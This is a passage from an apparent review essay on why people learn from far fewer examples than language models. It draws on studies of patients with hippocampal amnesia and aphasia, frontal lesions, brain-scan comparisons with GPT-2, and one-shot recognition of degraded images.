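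Greater capacity more easily explains why people can learn complicated rules than why they need so few examples. With 10 bits to describe a rule, a learner can consider about a thousand rules; with 20 bits, about a million. If all the rules are equally plausible and each example eliminates half of them, the learner with more capacity needs 20 examples instead of 10. More capacity reduces the number of examples needed only if the learner also prefers the right kind of rule, such as the simplest one that fits, so this version of the scale view still depends on an inductive bias.

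### Whether people have a mechanism of their own

In *Symbols and mental programs* (2022), Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues propose that only humans evolved an internal language of symbols, which they combine into short mental programs. Someone who sees a square can store it as "draw a line, turn a right angle, repeat four times" instead of remembering where each corner is. A learner who looks for short programs needs few examples, because a simple rule that fits several examples is unlikely to do so by accident. Bayesian program learning recognised handwritten characters in a similar way.

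Their main evidence comes from an experiment that Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues published in 2021. People and baboons saw six four-sided shapes and had to pick the one that differed from the rest. People made far fewer errors when the other five were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. This was true of French adults, kindergarten children, and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling. The baboons learned the task, but regular shapes were no easier for them. A standard image-recognition network predicted the baboons' errors well. To predict people's errors, the researchers also needed a model that represented right angles, parallel sides and equal lengths as symbols.

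All six shapes were on the screen at once, so a lack of memory doesn't obviously explain the baboons' result. That result is therefore harder for Cantlon and Piantadosi to explain than most differences between people and animals. But later findings weaken the claim that only people have this ability. In 2025, Philipp Schmidbauer and colleagues reported that two carrion crows also found the odd shape more easily when the others were regular. In 2024, Declan Campbell and colleagues found a similar preference for regular shapes in large pretrained neural networks, which have no built-in symbols for right angles or parallel lines. A network can apparently acquire this bias from enough data, but that doesn't explain how a kindergarten child acquires it from so little.

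Apes raised among people come closest to a comparison in which two species get the same data. In 1931, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. After nine months she understood nearly as many phrases as he did, but had not learned to say a word. The bonobo Kanzi learned to use symbols as an infant by watching researchers teach his adoptive mother, who learned very few herself. At eight, he correctly carried out 72% of 660 spoken requests, most of them unfamiliar, while a two-year-old girl managed 66%. Children of that age soon learn to produce long sentences, which Kanzi never did, even after decades among people who spoke to him. An ape can therefore learn a good deal of language from roughly the experience a child has, but it stops progressing much earlier. Apes have fewer cortical neurons than people and may also lack a mechanism that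 people have, and either difference could explain this.

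## What people with brain damage can still learn and reason about

Strokes, infections, loss of oxygen and surgery sometimes destroy the same brain structures in people that researchers destroy in rats. Researchers can test these patients on tasks that rats can't do, such as learning a rare word or solving a reasoning puzzle.

### What a dissociation can show

If brain damage takes away one ability and leaves another intact, the two probably depend on partly separate brain systems. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a dissociation. A single case can mislead, because the lost ability may just be the harder one. Someone with a weak leg, for example, may be able to walk but not climb stairs, because climbing takes more strength. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a second patient has kept the ability the first one lost and lost the one the first one kept.

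Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that each ability has its own component. In 1995, David Plaut described a simulated network that had learned to read words. Damage to one set of its connections mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and severe damage to another set mainly impaired its reading of concrete ones, even though the network used both sets to read both kinds of word.

The important comparison for the component view is between quick and slow learning. A patient who needs 50 repetitions to learn what other people learn in five may have lost a fast mechanism and now rely on a slow one, or she may have a single mechanism that works badly. Her rate of forgetting can help distinguish the two, because she would probably also forget quickly if her only mechanism worked badly.

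Most of these studies have fewer than ten patients, so one person's unusual strategy can change the result. The damage is also rarely complete. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* (Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues, 2007) tested four men on a game in which combinations of shapes and positions predicted sun or rain. The men learned less than healthy people, but still learned something. At least two of them still had about half of the hippocampus, which could have been enough for the learning they showed.

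What people can still learn also depends on which part of the hippocampus is damaged. In *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning*, Miller, Kennard and colleagues (2024) studied nine people with damage to a subregion called CA3. They could recognise a sequence of events shown at four places on a screen, but did no better than chance when the whole sequence had been shown in one place.

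### Adults with damage to the hippocampus

The best-known patient is Henry Molaison, known in research papers as H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus and some surrounding cortex on both sides of his brain. H.M. could still hold a conversation, name objects and recall facts he had learned before the operation. With practice he also got better at skills such as drawing while watching his hand in a mirror. But he could no longer form lasting memories of new events.

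*Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) reviews several attempts to teach new words and facts to people with hippocampal damage. In one, John Gabrieli and colleagues tried to teach H.M. the meanings of eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy people needed an average of 7.3 trials to learn them. H.M. had learned none when the researchers stopped after 20 trials. They estimated that he would have needed 335, about 46 times the healthy average. Another patient needed 48 trials to learn something that healthy people learned in four.

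H.M. did learn a little after his operation. He recognised the names of some people who had become famous since then, although he might know that someone was famous without knowing whether the person was a man or a woman.

Patients do much better when new material follows from what they already know. In an earlier experiment, Melissa Duff and colleagues asked four adults with hippocampal amnesia to describe abstract shapes to a partner who couldn't see their cards. The patients made up labels, such as "siesta man" for a shape that looked like someone leaning against a tree. Over repeated rounds, they needed fewer words and less time, improving as quickly as healthy people. They retained the labels just as well six months later. But when the partner made up the labels, patients learned very little, probably because someone else's label seemed arbitrary to them.

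This result fits the prior-knowledge view. It goes further than the experiment on rats and flavours, because Duff's patients learned at a normal rate with a damaged hippocampus, whereas the rats still needed theirs at first. However, the patients only had to settle on a description, not learn an unrelated fact.

*Cross-Situational Statistical Learning of New Words Despite Bilateral Hippocampal Damage* (Warren, Roembke and colleagues, 2020) tested whether patients could learn arbitrary words through repetition. On each trial, a patient saw two unfamiliar objects, heard a made-up word and chose the object she thought it named. A single trial didn't show which object was correct, but each word always came with its own object while the other object varied, so a patient could learn the word by tracking which object kept appearing with it.

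After hearing each of eight words 42 times, two of the three patients chose the right object on 77% and 75% of trials. Guessing would give 50%, and healthy people did better than the patients. Someone who knew half the words and guessed the rest would score 75%, so these two patients learned the equivalent of about four words.

The third patient stayed near chance, at 57%. He later said that he had alternated between the left and right objects. In a simpler task, where only the correct object appeared with each word, he scored 98%. The two successful patients still had much of their hippocampus, which was 53% smaller than expected in one and 28% smaller in the other. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn words slowly with a badly damaged hippocampus, but it doesn't show that they could do so without one.

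A patient called LSJ lost all of her right hippocampus and 96% of her left to encephalitis, along with much of the cortex nearby. She had been a skilled amateur violist and could still play from sheet music. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* (Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which she practised two of three viola pieces of similar difficulty composed for the study. Her playing of those two improved compared with the third, and the improvement was still there two weeks later, although she had no idea she had played them before.

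So other parts of the brain can learn complex new sequences with almost no help from the hippocampus. But LSJ learned through practice, within a skill she had built over decades. In other experiments she did badly at picking up regularities in sequences of shapes, syllables and tones, which is closer to what an infant must do with speech.

Some learning outside the hippocampus is quick. In *No effect of hippocampal lesions on stimulus-response bindings*, Henson, Horner and colleagues (2017) asked six patients with hippocampal damage whether various objects were bigger than a shoebox, showing each object twice. They then changed the comparison to a pencil case or a wheelie bin. Patients answered faster for objects they had already judged, but only if the correct answer was the same as before. Like healthy people, they had apparently linked each of 256 objects to an answer after seeing the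 object twice.

An earlier study of nine patients found no such links, but the researchers didn't report how far the damage extended. Patients with hippocampal damage can also learn in one trial to recognise an object in a degraded picture. These abilities help patients choose faster or see an image more clearly, but don't give them facts they can state.

### Growing up with a damaged hippocampus

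In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had lost hippocampal tissue at birth or in childhood. They had great difficulty remembering daily events, but they had learned to speak, read and write, attended mainstream schools, and scored in the low-average to average range on tests of language and general knowledge. Duff and colleagues recount that researchers had expected such early damage to severely impair a child's intellectual development. The theory of complementary learning systems proposes that general knowledge starts out as memories of events in the hippocampus. If so, these children should have acquired very little general knowledge.

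The condition is now called developmental amnesia. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes a later group of 18 patients whose IQs averaged 95 but whose scores on a similar scale for memory averaged 61. Healthy people average about 100 on both scales. The patients also did well on vocabulary tests, and their working memory, literacy and numeracy were normal.

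One of the original three, known as Jon, often visits the London laboratory. One day the lift at the underground station was broken, so he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift. When asked how he knew, he answered, "I always take the lift!" He had learned what usually happens without remembering individual journeys, including the one he had just made.

#### How many exposures a new fact takes

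In the laboratory, people with developmental amnesia learn facts slowly. Jon, who has the condition, watched old newsreels about events such as the Hindenburg disaster. After one viewing he recalled much less than two people of similar age and IQ. After four viewings he recalled as much as they did at first, but less the next day.

In another experiment, Jon and two other patients studied short texts up to six times. They could recall about 35% of the facts after the third reading, and further readings didn't help. In a third experiment, Jon tried to learn facts he didn't know. The university students he was compared with needed three presentations to learn the facts, but Jon had learned only half of them after six, even though his general knowledge was slightly better than theirs.

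These figures partly reflect the type of test. The patients who recalled 35% of the texts could pick out more than 80% of the correct answers from a list, about as many as healthy people. In *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*, Elward, Limond and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice tests to help H, an eight-year-old boy with the condition, learn new facts. He had an IQ of 116, but his delayed verbal memory was worse than that of 99.9% of children. He watched short educational videos six times each. He could later answer 76% of open questions about the content if he had answered multiple-choice questions after each viewing, but only 35% if he had practised with open questions instead.

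These patients retain what they learn. Twelve weeks after his first session, Jon recalled 17% of the facts, and the students recalled 20%. The students had learned quickly but had since forgotten most of what they learned.

Pauly-Takacs and Moulin (2025), in *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, studied CJ, a boy who had developed amnesia after treatment for brain tumours at the age of 11. His brain damage extended beyond the hippocampus. At 15 he learned 12 abbreviations, such as GDP, over three weekly sessions, with far more repetition than his younger sister needed. Five years later he still knew nine and she knew three. He rarely remembered where he had learned them. For example, he thought he knew VAT from going to the bank.

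CJ's extra practice may explain why he remembered more than his sister, and he may also have seen some of the abbreviations elsewhere. But together with Jon's results, his case suggests that these patients have lost a fast learning mechanism and kept a slow one that works well, since a single damaged mechanism would be unlikely to learn so slowly yet forget so little.

#### What this means for language

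Children with developmental amnesia lack a normal memory for events, but they learn to speak at the normal age. Nobody has counted the words they hear, but their parents surely don't talk to them thousands of times more than other parents talk to their children, so they learn language from roughly the same amount of speech as other children.

Slow learning need not stop a child from learning common words, because she hears them so often. Frank estimates that a five-year-old has heard 6 million to 60 million words. A word that makes up one in every 100,000 of those has come up 60 to 600 times, so a child who needed ten times as many exposures as her classmates could still learn it.

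Jon needed a few times as many presentations as the students to learn a fact. If a normal hippocampus speeds up learning by that much, it accounts for very little of the gap between people and language models, which is at least a thousandfold. This is a serious problem for any version of the component view in which a fast event memory explains how children learn language from so little input. That memory is still important for learning a new fact in one lesson, and patients with developmental amnesia do fall behind at school.

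One objection is that the patients still have some hippocampus. In the group of 18, it was 28% to 62% smaller than normal. Duff and colleagues mention a suggestion that a reduction of about 40% means nearly all the neurons have died. But Jon's remaining tissue apparently does something, because a brain scan showed that his hippocampus was more active when he thought about the few events he truly remembered than when he thought about events he only knew had happened.

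Duff and colleagues also object that researchers have compared memory tests, which measure what a patient learns in one session, with vocabulary tests, which measure what a patient has learned over a lifetime. On matched laboratory tasks, people with developmental amnesia perform much like people who lost the hippocampus as adults. Their knowledge may also differ subtly from that of healthy people. When one patient listed features of things such as squid, she gave as many as healthy people did, but fewer of hers described the things' surroundings, such as living in the ocean.

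These objections weaken the claim that the hippocampus plays no part in general knowledge. The children still acquired language, although a young brain may reorganise itself to do so. Adults seem less able to compensate. P.S., a woman who suffered hippocampal damage at 40, kept her old vocabulary but knew fewer of the words that entered the language afterwards than other people did.

### Whether amnesic patients can learn words by fast mapping

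A 2011 study seemed to show that adults could learn words quickly without the hippocampus. Tali Sharon, Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa adapted the fast-mapping method that Carey and Bartlett had used with children. They showed four amnesic patients an unfamiliar animal or fruit next to a familiar one and asked a question that used the unfamiliar name. To answer, the patient had to work out by elimination which picture the name referred to. In another condition, patients saw one picture with its name and tried to memorise the pairing.

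The patients then had to choose which of three pictures matched a name. They did worse than healthy people after memorising, as expected, but just as well after fast mapping, both ten minutes and a week later. If this is right, the cortex can store an arbitrary new word almost at once when a person works out its meaning, and a brain wouldn't need a separate fast store for this.

Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat the result, as Cooper, Greve and Henson (2018), in *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults*, report:

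- Christine Smith and colleagues used nearly the same procedure with seven patients. The patients did worse than healthy people in both conditions, and no better after fast mapping than after memorising.
- David Warren and Melissa Duff tested four patients with severe amnesia, who performed at chance, and six with milder amnesia, who gained nothing from fast mapping. They used a simpler instruction than the original question, so defenders of the method can say that they didn't test it properly.
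- Cooper and her colleagues tested three patients of their own. On average, the patients got 46% right after fast mapping and 53% after memorising. Guessing would give 33%.

The only successful replication came from the original group. Three new patients did as well as healthy people after fast mapping, but if the researchers soon gave some of the objects a second name, the patients remembered neither name. The group suggests that this kind of learning is very fragile and that other researchers may have used too many pictures. The group could be right, but a memory that a few more pictures can erase would be of little use to a child who hears new words all day.

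Elward and colleagues report that fast mapping has also failed to help people with developmental amnesia. According to *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, these patients show no benefit soon after learning but catch up later as healthy people forget. In *Response to commentaries on our review of Fast Mapping in adults* (2019), Cooper and her colleagues noted that most commentators shared their doubts, though some still found the evidence good.

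On present evidence, adults need the hippocampus to learn an arbitrary word from one or two exposures and still know it a week later. In-context learning doesn't give a language model this ability, so the evidence supports the component view for this kind of learning.

### Reasoning with very little language

Besides memory, the missing component could be deliberate reasoning, but people may reason with the same machinery they use for language. Researchers can test this by studying people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke in the left half of the brain.

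*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports tests of two men, S.A. and P.R., who lost most of their language regions to strokes. Neither could name a single object aloud. When asked to write the names of 60 objects, S.A. managed 24 and P.R. two. Both could match single words to pictures but had great difficulty matching sentences to pictures. Yet they did almost as well as healthy people at judging whether a drawing showed a plausible event. This requires knowing who is doing what to whom, which grammar also expresses.

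In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported that S.A. could reason about the causes of events and understand that another person held a false belief. In 2005, Varley and colleagues tested arithmetic in S.A., P.R. and a third man. All three could add, subtract, multiply and divide. They often misunderstood sentences whose meaning depends on word order, but they could solve subtractions in which the smaller number came first and problems with brackets. Evelina Fedorenko and Varley wrote in a 2016 review that people with severe aphasia can also solve logic problems and find their way around, which takes some planning.

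If people reasoned by predicting the next word, these men should have lost the ability to reason. Their cases are therefore good evidence against comparing human thought directly with a model trained only on text. They are weaker evidence against a language-model-like system in the broader sense, because S.A. may have judged the drawings with a predictive network that never depended on words.

The men had also learned arithmetic decades before their strokes. Their results show that an adult can use this knowledge without much language, but they don't show how many examples a child would need to learn arithmetic without language.

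Some researchers think these cases give too favourable a picture. Juliana Baldo and colleagues gave stroke patients a card-sorting test, in which the patient has to discover the sorting rule, and Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, in which one piece is missing from a pattern. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* reports that patients with poorer comprehension and naming also did worse on these tests. In a second study, people with aphasia had more trouble with items that required them to relate several features than with items they could solve by matching a pattern by eye.

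In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo's group attributes the conflicting findings to the choice of patients. People such as S.A. have lost grammar but understand many words, and may still be able to talk to themselves silently. Baldo's most severely affected patients did far worse than chance at matching words to pictures, and also did badly on reasoning tests.

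Language may help people solve hard new problems even if they can do familiar arithmetic without it. But a stroke that destroys word meanings may also damage neighbouring regions involved in reasoning, so both abilities could decline together without either depending on the other. A few patients who reason well with little language are therefore stronger evidence about whether reasoning depends on language than a correlation between the two abilities across many patients, provided that the language they have left is too little to reason with.

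### Damage to frontal and parietal control regions

Some regions at the front of the brain and in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back, become active during difficult tasks of almost any kind. Researchers call these regions the multiple-demand network, as *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* explains, and have linked them to fluid intelligence.

Tests of fluid intelligence require something like learning from few examples. In a typical item from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a person sees eight patterns in a grid and has to find the rules that connect them in order to choose the ninth. She can't rely on having seen the answer before, although practice with similar puzzles helps.

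*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compares 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people on this test. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, and those with damage on the right did worse than those with damage on the left. A smaller study, *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, also found lower fluid intelligence in patients with frontal damage, but no difference between left and right.

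*Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* also bears on the scale view's prediction that learning declines with the amount of tissue lost, wherever it was. Researchers measured how much damage each patient had in the multiple-demand network and elsewhere. Patients with more damage to this network tended to score lower on a non-verbal intelligence test (correlation −0.53). The correlation between total damage and score was only −0.19 and could easily have been due to chance.

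The location of the damage thus seems to matter more than its size, as the component view predicts. But the evidence is not clear-cut. Nine of the patients had also taken part in an earlier study with the same result, and without them the correlation for the multiple-demand network weakened to −0.39. Among all the patients, the correlation for damage outside both this network and the default-mode network, a set of regions used for comparison, was −0.35. The role of the parietal regions is less certain, because the larger study found a deficit only after frontal damage.

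Patients with frontal damage can usually still speak, while S.A. and P.R. can reason but hardly speak. Together, these cases come close to a double dissociation between language and the control of reasoning. A system that only predicted words would therefore lack something people use to solve new problems. But the patients' results don't show how these control regions work. The regions might test one hypothesis after another, or they might be a predictive network that can represent several relations at once.

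The loss is also much smaller than in amnesia. In the smaller study, frontal patients scored on average 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people, or at about the 32nd percentile. But these results may underestimate how much people depend on the control regions to find a rule, because when damage is on one side only, the other half of the brain may take over some of the work.

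## Brain scans and recordings in people

The studies of aphasia and frontal damage suggest that people use partly separate regions for language and for solving new problems. Researchers can scan both sets of regions in healthy people and compare activity in the language regions with activity inside a language model. In a common version of the component view, one part of the brain works much like a language model and another part makes quick learning possible. A close match between the language regions and the model would support the first half of this view.

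### How researchers compare a brain with a model

Most comparisons use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to active tissue. Researchers divide the image of the brain into small cubes called voxels. Each voxel contains a few hundred thousand neurons, and the scan averages their activity over several seconds. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, followed a common procedure:

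1. People read several hundred sentences in the scanner, and the researchers measure how strongly each voxel in the language regions responds to each sentence.
2. The researchers give a language model the same sentences and record the activity of its units at the last word. A layer of their version of GPT-2 has 768 units, so each sentence becomes a list of 768 numbers.
3. For each voxel, they use about 80% of the sentences to find the weighted sum of these numbers that comes closest to the voxel's responses.
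4. They use the same weights to predict the responses to the other 20%, and correlate the predictions with the real responses. They repeat this until they have held out every sentence once.

The predicted response to a sentence is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₇₆₈a₇₆₈ + c

where each a is the activity of one unit, and the weights w and the constant c come from step 3. With 768 weights and at most about 300 sentences to fit them to, the formula could match the first 80% perfectly even if the brain and the model had nothing in common. Only the predictions for held-out sentences are informative.

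Scans are noisy, so no model could predict them perfectly. Researchers estimate how well the best possible model of an average person would do, and divide the correlation between a model's predictions and the measured responses by this ceiling. For the sentences Hosseini and colleagues used, the ceiling is 0.32, so a model with a correlation of 0.16 scores 0.5. Even a model with a perfect score of 1 would account for only about 10% of the variation in the measured responses, since 0.32² is about 0.10.

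### Matching scans with a child's amount of text

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 40 models with several sets of brain data. The best models predicted nearly all the variation that the researchers considered explainable. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, while scores on other language tasks showed no such relationship. The researchers concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language.

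In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published a study of nine people with epilepsy whose doctors had placed electrodes on the surface of their brains. The patients listened to a half-hour podcast story. The researchers could use the identity of a word to predict some of the brain activity up to two seconds before the word began, and their predictions were better when the word was easy to guess. After the word, brain activity depended on how improbable the word had been according to GPT-2.

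The models in these studies had trained on far more words than a child hears. Hosseini and colleagues therefore trained the same small version of GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words. They consider 100 million words comparable to what a child hears in ten years. The model trained on 100 million words matched the scans as well as a fully trained GPT-2, while the models trained on 1 million or 10 million did worse.

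However, the model did not use its text as efficiently as a child does. Its predictions were best after it had processed about 1.9 billion tokens, which meant going over the same text more than ten times. In a second experiment, the researchers tested a GPT-2 model at several points while it trained on a much larger collection of text. After a single pass through about 105 million tokens, it still matched the scans significantly worse than a fully trained model, but it caught up after about 1 billion.

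Models that match brain scans equally well can also differ in language ability. As models trained on more text, they kept getting better at predicting the next word, but past a certain point their match with the scans stopped improving. A weak model's score therefore can't show that it has a person's command of language. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that finer recordings might still distinguish weak models from strong ones.

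In a rare study that included children, Linnea Evanson and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes in the brains of 46 children, teenagers and adults with epilepsy as they listened to *The Little Prince*. The youngest children's brains already responded to speech sounds much as adults' did, but responses to whole words appeared only in older participants. As a language model trained, it also developed representations that the researchers could find only in adult brains. This suggests that people and models learn in a similar order, but it doesn't explain why people need so much less text.

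### Simpler explanations for the match

In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the brain data from Schrimpf and colleagues' study. In the main dataset, the sentences came in short passages, each on one topic. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so they often fitted the weights to one sentence of a passage and tested them on the next. Activity in a scan changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences tend to get similar responses whatever they are about. Feghhi and colleagues built a feature that encoded only which sentences were close together in time. This feature, which contained no language, predicted the responses better than the language models did.

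They then kept neighbouring sentences together when they divided the data. Untrained networks, which had scored surprisingly well in the 2021 study, now predicted nothing beyond what could be predicted from a sentence's length and its position in the passage. Trained models did better, but these two features and static word vectors (lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning and are the same in every sentence) accounted for most of their success. Context and sentence structure accounted for the small remainder.

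Hosseini and colleagues likened an untrained network's starting weights to brain structure shaped by evolution. They found that one set of random starting weights scored well above chance and another scored about zero. Their analogy would fit the prior-knowledge view, but if the better score came only from sentence length and position, it isn't evidence for or against inborn knowledge of language.

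Carina Kauf and colleagues, in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024), also found that grammar contributed little to the match between language models and the brain. They scrambled or removed words in the sentences they gave the model, then compared the model with brain responses to the original sentences. Removing nouns, verbs and other words that carry meaning reduced the match much more than changing the word order did.

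Part of the match between language models and brain activity remains when the sentences are unrelated and equally long. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues scanned five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They used GPT-2's internal activity to predict how strongly the language regions would respond to new sentences, and the predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38. They then searched for sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses and showed them to new people. Responses were about 86% stronger than for ordinary sentences when the prediction was strong, and about 98% weaker when it was weak. Sentence length alone couldn't have predicted these differences.

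In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, including Schrimpf, compared models with the brain on a larger and stricter set of tests, where the models no longer came close to the ceiling. The match improved as models learned the rules of language, but was less closely related to their knowledge of the world or ability to reason. Once a model predicted words better than people do, further progress didn't make it more like the brain. Larger models didn't reliably match better either when the researchers used the same number of features from each model. So the current evidence supports a partial resemblance between language models and the brain's language regions, but not the near-perfect match the 2021 result suggested.

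Even a real match between language models and the brain wouldn't show that the brain learns by predicting words. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argue in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) that language models match the brain because they learn features useful for many purposes. They point out that the layers best at predicting the next word are not those that best match the brain. A network that learned equally useful features in some other way might match the brain just as well.

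### Whether listeners predict the next word

Goldstein and colleagues found that a listener's brain activity is related to a word before anyone says it. This could happen whether or not the listener predicts the word. For example, "peanut" and "jelly" often occur together, so when someone hears "peanut butter and jelly", the brain's response to "peanut" already contains some information about "jelly". A researcher who knows that "jelly" comes next could use it to predict this response, even if the listener expects nothing.

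In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026), Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues argue that such relationships between words can explain both the early signal and why it is stronger for predictable words, since the preceding words by definition carry more information about a predictable word. In the commentary *Language Models* (2026), Antonello agrees that apparent signs of future words may come from the structure of language.

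In *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models*, Kölbl, Rampp and colleagues (2026) combined electrical and magnetic recordings to study anticipation during continuous speech. Patrick Krauss, one of the researchers, takes it as established that brains and language models organise language in similar ways. In *Language processing* (Stein, 2026), he asks why two such different systems do so and where the similarity ends.

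Researchers can also measure how the brain responds after a word arrives. They use a language model to calculate the word's surprisal, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the word. This is the same as the model's error during training. If the brain responds more strongly to words with high surprisal, it was probably expecting something else, although an improbable word may also be harder to fit into the sentence.

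Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025) used this method to study phrases in *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, and their full paper appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. In "the old man fed the ducks", "the old man" is a phrase, and "fed" begins a new one. In three experiments with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, they measured the response to the surprisal of morphemes, the smallest units of meaning. The response was stronger within a phrase than across a phrase boundary, and the size of the difference depended on how certain the boundary was. They found the same pattern in electrode recordings from people listening to stories in English.

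According to the Ernst Strüngmann Institute (2026), one of the two institutions where Zou works, the brain balances the accuracy of its predictions against the effort they require, because working memory is limited. A language model doesn't have this reason to predict less at the end of a phrase, because it does the same amount of computation for every token and can use all the text in its prompt each time.

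The institute's conclusion that the brain is not a machine for predicting the next word is reasonable if it means that the brain doesn't predict every word as accurately as it can. But a predictive network with little working memory might also learn to save effort at boundaries, so this difference doesn't show that the brain has another kind of mechanism. It also doesn't explain why people need less data, unless organising words into phrases makes language easier to learn. These experiments tested adults who already knew the language, and nobody measured whether a wrong prediction changed the connections in their brains. Such a change would make the language regions a language-model-like system as defined here.

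### The language network and the multiple-demand network

Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues identify the brain regions that respond specifically to language by comparing a person's brain activity while reading sentences with their activity while reading lists of nonsense words such as "blork". They do this separately for each person because the regions' exact positions vary, so averaging many people's scans can blend them with neighbouring regions that do something else. These regions, called the language network, lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes and respond to both speech and writing.

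In 2011, Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher tested the brain's language regions with arithmetic, music, memory tasks and tasks that required ignoring distracting information. The regions showed little or no response to most of them. In 2013, Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher used seven tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes were more active during the hard versions, although the tasks had little else in common. These parts belong to the multiple-demand network, and some of those in the frontal lobe lie right beside language regions.

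Later studies looked at activities in which the two networks might overlap:

- Evgeniia Diachek and colleagues (2020) combined 30 experiments on language comprehension with nearly 500 participants. The multiple-demand network responded when people had to do an additional task, such as answering questions, but hardly at all when they simply read or listened.
- Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2020) scanned programmers who read computer code. The code consistently activated the multiple-demand network, but the language network responded weakly or inconsistently, although code contains words and has a grammar.
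- Hope Kean and colleagues (2025) tested people on logic problems, including ones in which they had to find a rule from a few examples. The language network was not engaged.

Kean's result is especially relevant to learning from few examples because it suggests that adults can work out a rule from examples without much help from the brain regions that most resemble a language model. Together, these scans and the cases of people who reason well despite severe aphasia are good evidence that the brain needs more than its language network to solve new problems.

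### What separate activity shows about learning

Two brain regions can be active at different times and still learn in the same way. They may specialise because they receive different information or have different connections. For example, one region in the left half of the brain responds strongly to written words only in people who have learned to read. Writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a region for it, so this region must have acquired its role through experience.

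Language models also develop specialised parts. In another 2025 study, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied Fedorenko's comparison of sentences and nonsense words to 18 models, and in each they found units that responded mainly to language. Switching these units off made the models much worse at language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units had little effect. In some models they also found units specialised for reasoning. The same training method had adjusted the weights of all these units.

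Separate networks in the brain are therefore compatible with Byrnes's view that the whole cortex uses one learning algorithm, and equally compatible with the view that the frontal lobes have a special one. To decide between the two, researchers would have to see how connections between neurons change while a person learns, as they have done with hippocampal cells in mice. But fMRI measures blood flow, and even electrodes in the brain usually record only activity.

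### Recognising a degraded picture after one clear view

Some recent experiments on people study learning from one example, using pictures called Mooney images. A researcher turns a photograph, for example of a giraffe, into black and white patches, and most people see only meaningless blobs. After seeing the original photograph once, they recognise the giraffe in the same blobs, and the effect can last for months.

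In *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior* (2019), Flounders, González-García and colleagues showed 18 people 33 such pictures, six times each before the clear version and six times after. People consistently recognised 34% of them before and 87% after. Looking at a degraded picture repeatedly did not help, and neither did seeing an unrelated photograph. In MEG recordings, the brain began to respond differently about 0.3 seconds after a picture appeared, and the responses to different pictures became more distinct from about 0.5 seconds. By then, the brain has usually finished recognising a clear picture. The researchers suggest that recognising a degraded one requires signals to travel back and forth between regions.

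In *Neural and Computational Mechanisms Underlying One-shot Perceptual Learning in Humans*, published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, Ayaka Hachisuka, Jonathan Shor, Xujin Chris Liu and colleagues tried to find where the brain stores what it learns from the clear picture. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where most of them work, initial behavioural tests showed that people learned just as well when the researchers changed a picture's size, but less well when they rotated or moved it. People seem to have stored a visual pattern in a form that doesn't depend on size, because rotation shouldn't have mattered if they had stored only the idea of a giraffe.

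The researchers then used a 7-tesla scanner to look for a brain region that represents pictures in this way. The scanner's magnetic field is more than twice as strong as that of most hospital scanners, which allows finer detail. Only the high-level visual cortex represented pictures this way. Its neurons respond to whole objects and to large areas of the visual field.

Scans are too slow to show which region changes first, so the researchers also recorded from patients who already had electrodes implanted in their brains as part of treatment for seizures. It took them six years to find 19 suitable patients, Shor told the New York University student newspaper Washington Square News (2026). The earliest change at the moment of recognition was again in the high-level visual cortex. Earlier studies had also found changes in the frontal and parietal lobes, so other regions probably take part in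 recognition. The researchers call the high-level visual cortex the most likely site of the learning. Shor says a definitive test would be to disrupt this region and see whether people stop recognising the pictures.

Finally, the researchers built a vision transformer, a network that processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. They added a module that holds information from earlier images, and top-down feedback connections that use this information to influence how the network processes the current image. After training on many images, the model could use a single clear picture about as well as people do, and better than leading models without such a module.

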